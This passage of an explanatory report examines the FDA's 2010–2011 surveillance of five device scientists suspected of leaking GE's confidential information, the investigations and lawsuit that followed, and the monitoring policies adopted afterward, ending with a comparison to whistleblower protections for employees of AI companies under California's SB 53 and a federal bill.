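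Officials also disagreed about the log-on banner, the notice that FDA staff had to accept before using their computers. The older version said the FDA owned all data on the computer and could monitor, record, copy or disclose it to protect the agency's "rights and property." Using the system counted as consent. The banner added, in capitals, "THERE IS NO RIGHT OF PRIVACY IN THIS SYSTEM."

The newer version of the warning said users had "no reasonable expectation of privacy" and allowed monitoring for "any lawful government purpose." It also extended the warning to every storage device attached to the network. Davis said Albaugh had the wording changed before the monitoring began because he thought it was not "tight enough." Albaugh could not remember when the change was made.

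The documents suggest that the newer banner came into use later than Davis said. The FDA told Issa that it had been in use since at least September 2010 and that a "similar" one was in place when the monitoring started. The Inspector General identifies the older wording as the banner in use just before and during the monitoring. If so, the contractor was copying personal thumb drives before the banner mentioned them. The scientists had still clicked "OK" on a very broad warning.

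The start date of the monitoring is also disputed. The plaintiffs alleged that it may have begun in 2009, and Issa wrote to the FDA that the first documented interception of an email was in January of that year. The FDA denied monitoring any of the five scientists before 22 April 2010. It said older emails appeared in the files because the scientists had reopened them after that date. This is plausible, and the Inspector General's reviewers, who received more than six terabytes of FDA records, give the same start date. But they did not hear the scientists' side, because the scientists' lawyer did not answer their requests for information.

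The FDA says it monitored five people, while the National Whistleblowers Center thought the files indicated at least seven, with 14 more listed as collaborators. Some of this disagreement may arise because the FDA could collect a person's private documents without monitoring that person's computer, if a monitored colleague had copies. For example, the files contained the signature pages of OSC complaints by Nicholas and Nancy Wersto, although neither was among the five.

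### What the monitoring found

The FDA never proved who had leaked to the press. Congressional investigators asked Shuren whether the agency had found proof that Smith gave journalists confidential information, and he answered, "Not to my recollection." The contractor examined Smith's computer after he left and found no such evidence. Smith's many emails with reporters show that he was talking to them, but not that he sent them GE's documents.

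In his letter of 28 June, Shuren told the Inspector General that the monitoring had also shown Smith and other employees sharing nonpublic information with at least one former FDA employee. The information came from applications for a digital mammography system, spine-analysis software and infant feeding tubes. Some of the employees were reviewing the first two products and might have wanted a former colleague's opinion. But Shuren saw no apparent justification for sharing information about the feeding tubes, which the employees sharing it were not assigned to review.

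CDRH also judged some later emails to be unauthorized disclosures. In March and April 2011 it sent four letters of apology to companies, telling them that an employee had disclosed their confidential commercial information by email in July or August 2010. These emails could not have been the leak GE complained about, because they came months after the New York Times article.

People on both sides later conflated the two results. Canterbury told the hearing that the congressional staff had found no evidence of unauthorized disclosures, but their finding covered only leaks to the press. Shuren said the monitoring had confirmed unauthorized disclosures to "members of the public", which is true by CDRH's own judgment but does not answer the original question. According to the joint staff report, the only disclosures the FDA found in Hardy's case were to Congress.

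Shuren's view of the rules seems to have changed. According to the Inspector General, he told Pastel during the monitoring that he understood staff could give confidential commercial information to the press if they thought the FDA was ignoring an urgent danger to public health. In 2014 he told the House committee that the law prohibited any FDA employee, "whistleblower or not," from disclosing the information at issue.

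### The attempts to bring a criminal case

The FDA repeatedly asked the Inspector General to investigate. Its internal affairs office forwarded GE's complaint on 14 May 2010, three weeks after the monitoring began. Four days later the Inspector General's office declined, saying the referral contained no evidence of a crime. It also reminded the FDA that the law allows some disclosures to Congress and the media about public safety.

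In his letter of 28 June, Shuren again asked the Inspector General's office to investigate, this time enclosing captured emails. The joint staff report describes the office's response as another refusal, but a letter in the report's appendix shows that the office opened an investigation on 31 July. It took the evidence to the Justice Department, whose Public Integrity Section declined on 3 November to prosecute Smith or the others.

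The Inspector General closed the case on 15 November, noting that CDRH "indicated it had developed sufficient evidence" to deal with the matter administratively. Shuren later cited this as showing that the Inspector General recognized the evidence was sufficient. As Canterbury pointed out at the hearing, the Inspector General was only reporting what CDRH had said about its own evidence.

In February 2011 Shuren asked for an investigation of a different matter, two employees' secret recordings of calls and meetings. The Inspector General's office declined the request in June. The FDA continued to monitor Hardy's computer until May.

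### What happened to the five scientists

Four of the five lost their positions. The dates come from the FDA, the Inspector General and the National Whistleblowers Center.

| Scientist | Monitored | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Smith | 22 April to 7 July 2010 | On leave from 7 July 2010; appointment expired 31 July |
| Paul Hardy | 24 May 2010 to 5 May 2011 | Off duty with pay from 5 May 2011; terminated 9 October 2011 |
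| Ewa Czerska | 30 June to 6 December 2010 | Notice of removal 6 December 2010; removed 29 April 2011; temporarily reappointed February 2012 |
| Unnamed staff fellow | 30 June to 5 November 2010 | Appointment expired 6 November 2010 |
| R. Lakshmi Vishnuvajjala | From 30 June 2010 to late 2011 | Still at CDRH in February 2014 |

The HHS Office of Inspector General attributes Smith's departure to what the monitoring found. That can only be part of the explanation, since his managers had wanted to let his contract lapse two years earlier. This time Shuren supported them and asked the commissioner's office to back the decision, which also went to the health department's acting general counsel for review.

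Czerska's case is the clearest, because the FDA said it removed her for disclosing confidential information without authorization. She returned under an agreement between the OSC, the FDA and its parent department, and her reappointment lasted until September 2013.

Hardy was an officer in the Commissioned Corps of the US Public Health Service, a uniformed service with its own promotion system. The FDA said he was terminated because a promotion board did not recommend him in September 2011. The OSC intervened that year, seeking quick action to protect him as a whistleblower, but the FDA still listed him as terminated in its July 2012 account.

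### How the monitoring became public

The scientists learned about the monitoring partly from documents they obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Six current and former employees sued in January 2012, and the Washington Post reported on the lawsuit on 29 January. Issa wrote to the FDA with questions on 9 February and waited five months for an answer.

Meanwhile, the government accidentally published the captured files. The FDA wanted printable copies of its surveillance records, and a support office in its parent department gave the job to a contractor, Quality Associates. On 3 May the contractor put about 80,000 pages on a public website, where anyone could search them until 9 May. The pages included messages to Congress, the OSC and lawyers, as well as confidential FDA documents of the kind the monitoring was supposed to protect.

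The department said it had told Quality Associates that the material was sensitive, while the company said it had followed instructions. Congressional investigators found no written record of a warning. Officials completed the order form only after the job was finished, and someone had ticked "no" on it for both personal and sensitive information. Issa told the hearing that Hardy found the files by searching for his own name on Google, while the National Whistleblowers Center wrote that it had found them through its own Google search.

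One captured email came from an FDA employee who was reluctant to file a complaint with the OSC because it would make people "really unhappy." A correspondent reassured her that the names of people who filed were secret, but her name was among the material that ended up on the internet.

The FDA finally answered Issa on 13 July 2012 and confirmed the five names and the dates. The New York Times reported on the monitoring the next day, and within a week the health secretary asked the Inspector General to review it.

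## What the investigators and the court decided, and the rules that followed

The Inspector General released his review of the monitoring on 25 February 2014, the evening before Issa's hearing. Issa and Grassley published their joint staff report the next morning. The two teams had largely the same facts but reached different conclusions about the law.

### The two verdicts

The HHS Office of Inspector General found that CDRH had good reason to worry about leaks, because newspapers had quoted internal documents and cited agency scientists as their source. It also accepted that the log-on banner had warned the staff. But it faulted the FDA for installing the software first and thinking about the law afterwards. CDRH should have asked a lawyer beforehand:

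- whether the leak was a crime or only a breach of regulations
- whether the banner had removed all of the scientists' privacy rights, and whether the search was justified and suitably limited
- whether the five were legally whistleblowers, and how to avoid retaliating against them
- whether the federal wiretap law applied

The Inspector General left these questions open because the scientists' lawsuit was still pending.

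The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's joint staff report went further, calling the surveillance "not lawful" to the extent that it captured messages to Congress and the OSC. It also said the officials responsible appeared to be engaging in a form of retaliation. The report argued that recording these disclosures was illegal because federal law protects them. But a law against punishing an employee for writing to Congress does not obviously forbid an employer to see the letter. The argument is stronger under another statute, the Lloyd-La Follette Act, which bars interference with a federal employee's right to give Congress information. Secretly recording the drafts could count as interference, but no court has decided whether it did in this case.

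Politics also affected how people used the two reports. At the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's hearing, Representative Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out that only Republican staff had written the joint report. He said the investigation had found no evidence that the FDA monitored anyone in order to retaliate. Issa incorrectly said that the Inspector General had confirmed the retaliation.

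Neither report is strong evidence about motive. Issa declined to call the scientists for interviews, saying they feared reprisals, and Grassley said his side had talked only to their lawyers. The Inspector General had not heard from the scientists either. His office had also played a part in the events it was reviewing, because in 2010 it took the emails the FDA had captured to the Justice Department.

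### The FDA's defense

Walter Harris, the FDA's chief operating officer, had joined the agency after the monitoring. He told the hearing that the FDA cannot judge a product without the maker's secrets, and that leaking them can break the law and expose the agency to lawsuits. He relied heavily on the Inspector General's findings that the agency's concern about leaks was reasonable and that nobody had designed the monitoring to capture messages to Congress.

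Shuren explained why CDRH had not simply left the matter to investigators. In early 2010 the commissioner had barred the FDA's Office of Internal Affairs from investigating alleged crimes by employees who had complained about the agency, because Grassley objected to that office investigating whistleblowers. Such cases now had to go to the Inspector General, who would not open one without adequate evidence, and Shuren said this "caught us in a bind."

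The bind was real, but it explains why the monitoring continued better than why it began. The FDA took GE's complaint to the Inspector General only after Spector had been running for three weeks.

Shuren also said the leaks had made other scientists afraid to put opinions in writing in case they ended up in the press. He had offered to move the whole radiological devices branch to another office with new managers, and the complainants accepted. Within weeks, he said, they were making the same complaints about the new managers. If so, he had tried something less drastic than surveillance, though the scientists were not there to give their side.

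### Privacy at a government computer

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and applies to the government even as an employer. In *O'Connor v. Ortega* (1987), the Supreme Court held that public employees keep this protection at work, but that office practices and rules can make it unreasonable to expect privacy there. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, courts have accepted that a sufficiently broad banner can remove any reasonable expectation of privacy. The FDA's banner was very broad, so the agency would probably have won on this point for email that Smith opened on his FDA laptop.

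The personal thumb drives are a harder case, especially the one from which the contractor recovered deleted files. Staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform argued that even the later banner, which covered attached devices, did not suggest such a search.

A court might also have looked beyond the banner. In *City of Ontario v. Quon*, which the Supreme Court decided eight weeks after the monitoring began, a police department had read the text messages on an officer's work pager. The Court did not decide whether the officer could expect privacy. It asked whether the search was reasonable anyway, using a two-part test from *O'Connor*:

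1. The search must be justified at the start. The employer needs reasonable grounds to think it will turn up evidence of misconduct at work, or needs it for some other work purpose, such as finding a file.
2. The search must be permissible in scope. The methods must be reasonably related to its purpose and not excessively intrusive given the suspected misconduct, though they need not be the least intrusive available.

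The monitoring of Smith probably passes the first part, since the New York Times had quoted him and he had opened an earlier leaked memo without a valid reason. The FDA also had some grounds for monitoring the other four. Shuren wrote to the deputy commissioner in July 2010 that they were "parties to the disclosure of confidential information" to a former colleague.

The second part is harder for the FDA. In *Quon*, the department obtained two months of messages, and its investigator reviewed only those the officer had sent on duty. The FDA recorded everything on its employees' screens, in one case for over a year, after a complaint about a leak that had already happened. Some of the captured material was also legally privileged. According to the plaintiffs, Smith was a licensed attorney representing his colleagues in an OSC complaint, so a recording of his screen could include his clients'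 confidences.

The Inspector General found no record of why the FDA had chosen these tools and no document explaining the search terms used with EnCase. FDA staff could not produce the contractor's specifications for the Spector monitoring or recall their contents. He wrote that the missing records made it hard to judge whether the searches were reasonable.

### Consent to interception

The federal wiretap law, known as Title III, generally requires the government to get a court order before intercepting email as someone sends it, unless at least one party to the communication has consented. The log-on banner treated use of the system as consent, which gave the FDA a good defense. Under federal law, it would not have mattered that the congressional staff at the other end had not consented.

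A separate law restricts how the government obtains stored email from a provider such as Google. It would matter only if the FDA had gone to the provider, and there is no evidence that it did.

### Whether a leak can be protected

Even if employees consented to monitoring, it could still have been retaliation. The Whistleblower Protection Act forbids agencies from taking a "personnel action" against an employee because of a protected disclosure. The HHS Office of Inspector General thought the term was broad enough to include singling someone out for surveillance. It also noted that the Act can protect disclosures to the press, unless they are "specifically prohibited by law."

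Whether leaking GE's information fell under that exception depends on which rule the leak broke:

| Rule | What it forbids | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| 21 U.S.C. 331(j) | Disclosing trade secrets that companies submit to the FDA, except to Congress | Statute |
| 18 U.S.C. 1905 | Disclosing trade secrets and confidential business information without legal authorization | Statute |
| 21 CFR 20.61 | Releasing trade secrets or confidential commercial information outside set procedures | FDA regulation |
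| 21 CFR 807.95 | Disclosing that certain device applications exist | FDA regulation |

In January 2015, the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* that "law" in the exception does not include regulations. A federal air marshal had told a reporter that the government was cutting protection on overnight flights to save money on hotels. The government fired him for revealing security information that a regulation prohibited him from disclosing. A statute required the agency to write rules about secrecy but did not itself prohibit the disclosure.

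The ruling would have helped whoever leaked GE's application. GE complained partly that the leak revealed the application's existence, and the rule specifically protecting that fact is a regulation. The FDA would have had to rely on the two statutes. The first covers only trade secrets, and Issa argued that the article had revealed nothing about how to make the product.

The second statute gave the FDA a better argument because it covers business information generally. But it exempts disclosures authorized by law, and a whistleblower could argue that the Whistleblower Protection Act authorized this one. To be protected, the leaker would also have needed to reasonably believe that the documents showed wrongdoing or danger. *MacLean* therefore weakens Shuren's claim that the law prohibited the disclosure by any employee, "whistleblower or not," but does not establish that the leak was protected.

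### Hardy v. Hamburg

The scientists brought twelve claims in their lawsuit, mostly that the surveillance and the dismissals violated their constitutional rights to free speech, privacy and property. On 23 September 2014, Judge Reggie Walton of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed all twelve claims. He wrote that the allegations, "if true, are troubling," but that he was not addressing their merits.

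The main obstacle was the Civil Service Reform Act, which requires complaints about personnel actions to go to the OSC first. Walton had to decide whether targeted surveillance was a personnel action. The statute does not list surveillance, and the question appeared to be new in his circuit. He concluded that it was best understood as a "disciplinary or corrective action", partly because the scientists had described it as punishment for whistleblowing. They had not finished the administrative process, so he had no jurisdiction over most of their claims.

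The scientists replied that a search is different from a personnel decision. The Supreme Court had written in 1983 that wiretapping and warrantless searches were not personnel actions under the civil service rules, and the appeals court above Walton had relied on that passage. Walton answered that those cases had not involved constitutional violations arising from prohibited personnel actions. His answer is a little circular, since the two sides disagreed about whether this search was a personnel action.

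The ruling still has some value for whistleblowers. If surveillance is a personnel action, an employee can take it to the OSC as retaliation without having lost a job or pay. But this broad reading of the scientists' protection also kept them out of court.

Two of the plaintiffs might not have counted as federal employees under the Act. Nicholas had worked through a contractor program, and the parties disagreed about Smith's status. Walton said their claims were not ready for a court while the OSC was still considering them.

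When Hardy joined the lawsuit, no statute protected Commissioned Corps officers like him from retaliation for whistleblowing, and the Merit Systems Protection Board had already turned him away for this reason. Grassley told the Senate that the FDA had gone after an employee because it knew the Whistleblower Protection Act did not cover him. Congress extended protection to these officers in July 2012, apparently in response to Hardy's case. Walton then ended Hardy's lawsuit by ruling that he had to use the new administrative remedy instead.

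The scientists' claim under the Lloyd-La Follette Act, the law on giving information to Congress, was the closest to the staff report's conclusion. The government argued that individuals cannot sue under the Act. The scientists' lawyers did not answer that argument, so Walton treated the point as conceded and the claim failed.

### The retaliation complaints

Walton dismissed the case "without prejudice", so the scientists could sue again after the administrative process. They had filed complaints with the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) in February 2012. The OSC then widened an existing investigation to cover new allegations, including that the FDA had spied on messages to the OSC and tried to have the whistleblowers prosecuted. The OSC told members of Congress that it was troubled by evidence suggesting the FDA had used surveillance to retaliate.

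The complaints were still pending when Walton ruled more than two years later. Czerska had returned to the FDA temporarily under an agreement involving the OSC. Neither that agreement nor the OSC's October 2015 letter to Obama, which was about the devices, resolved whether the agency had retaliated.

A decision on the merits might have depended on the burden of proof. A federal whistleblower must show that a protected disclosure was a contributing factor in the agency's action. The agency must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. The FDA could point to GE's letter, which complained about the leak less than a week before the monitoring began. The scientists could cite later events, including, by their account, a warning letter that the FDA sent Vishnuvajjala in February 2011 because she had not reported private emails that the agency had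 intercepted.

### Rules on monitoring since 2012

The government began changing its rules before either investigation was finished. On 20 June 2012 the White House budget office told all agencies to make sure monitoring did not discourage employees from reporting wrongdoing through the proper channels. It attached a memo in which the OSC accepted that monitoring can be legitimate but said that targeting disclosures to the OSC or inspectors general was "highly problematic".

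That wording has two weaknesses. It omits Congress, an omission that staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform asked the OSC to correct. It also refers to monitoring "specifically designed" to capture protected messages, and the Inspector General found no evidence that the FDA designed its monitoring that way. An agency could therefore record everything, as the FDA did, without clearly violating the memo.

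Congress passed the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act that November. It reversed court decisions that had denied protection to employees who reported a problem to a supervisor or as part of their normal duties. This matters to device reviewers, whose job includes writing down what is wrong with a product. The Act also protects employees who disclose censorship of research or technical information if they reasonably believe the censorship endangers the public. It does not specifically regulate computer monitoring.

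In September 2012 FDA Commissioner Margaret Hamburg ordered written procedures, and the agency required its chief counsel's written approval for any new use of Spector. In June 2013 the FDA's parent department told its agencies to get written authorization and legal advice before monitoring anyone, and gave them 90 days to write their own policies. The FDA issued an interim policy on 26 September 2013.

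Under the interim policy, only the commissioner, the deputy commissioner or the chief operating officer could authorize monitoring. A request had to state the reason for monitoring, the supporting facts, the proposed scope and the least invasive approach. A committee and a lawyer then reviewed it. The policy prohibited targeting communications with Congress, the OSC, law enforcement, union officials or private attorneys.

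The HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that this met all its recommendations, though it found the policy unclear about suspected misconduct that broke no written rule. The staff report objected that the policy required senior officials to sign off but did not stop them from seeing protected messages or using them against the employee. It said the FDA should filter out such messages and not keep or share them.

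Walter Harris told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that monitoring now stopped as soon as staff found a protected message, and that the matter went to him and then to lawyers. Issa replied that somebody still had to see the message to recognize it as protected. Canterbury noted that the policy guaranteed a legal review before monitoring began but did not guarantee one of the material collected. She added that a list of protected recipients would not help an employee who lawfully contacted a journalist.

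The policy would probably have made a difference in 2010, as McKee acknowledged. Someone would have had to explain in writing why a past leak called for recording future activity, and a lawyer might have suggested searching old email first. But if the officials had still chosen Spector, it would have captured the same messages to Congress.

Sign-off also works only if managers listen to objections. The Federal Maritime Commission, a small agency that regulates shipping, used the same software on selected employees. According to the staff report, the commission's inspector general asked managers to stop because of concerns about privacy rules, but they continued.

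### Whistleblower laws for AI companies

Most of these rules don't apply to private AI companies, because the Fourth Amendment restrains the government and the Whistleblower Protection Act covers federal staff. A newer state law and a federal bill address AI companies directly, though neither mentions the FDA case. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced models. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would apply nationally.

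SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers their reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with power to investigate, if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law's transparency rules or poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A dispute like the one over GE's software, about a small radiation risk to each of many patients, would not meet that threshold.

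Grassley's bill, as introduced, is broader. It covers employees and contractors generally, explicitly includes reports to Congress, and extends to a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety. Neither text specifically protects going to the press, though under *MacLean* federal employees are sometimes protected when they do so.

SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public-records law, so reporting does not make a company's trade secrets public. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law.

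Neither SB 53 nor the bill specifically limits how a company monitors its employees' computers. SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, but a program like Spector on an employee's laptop could record the report as the employee typed it.
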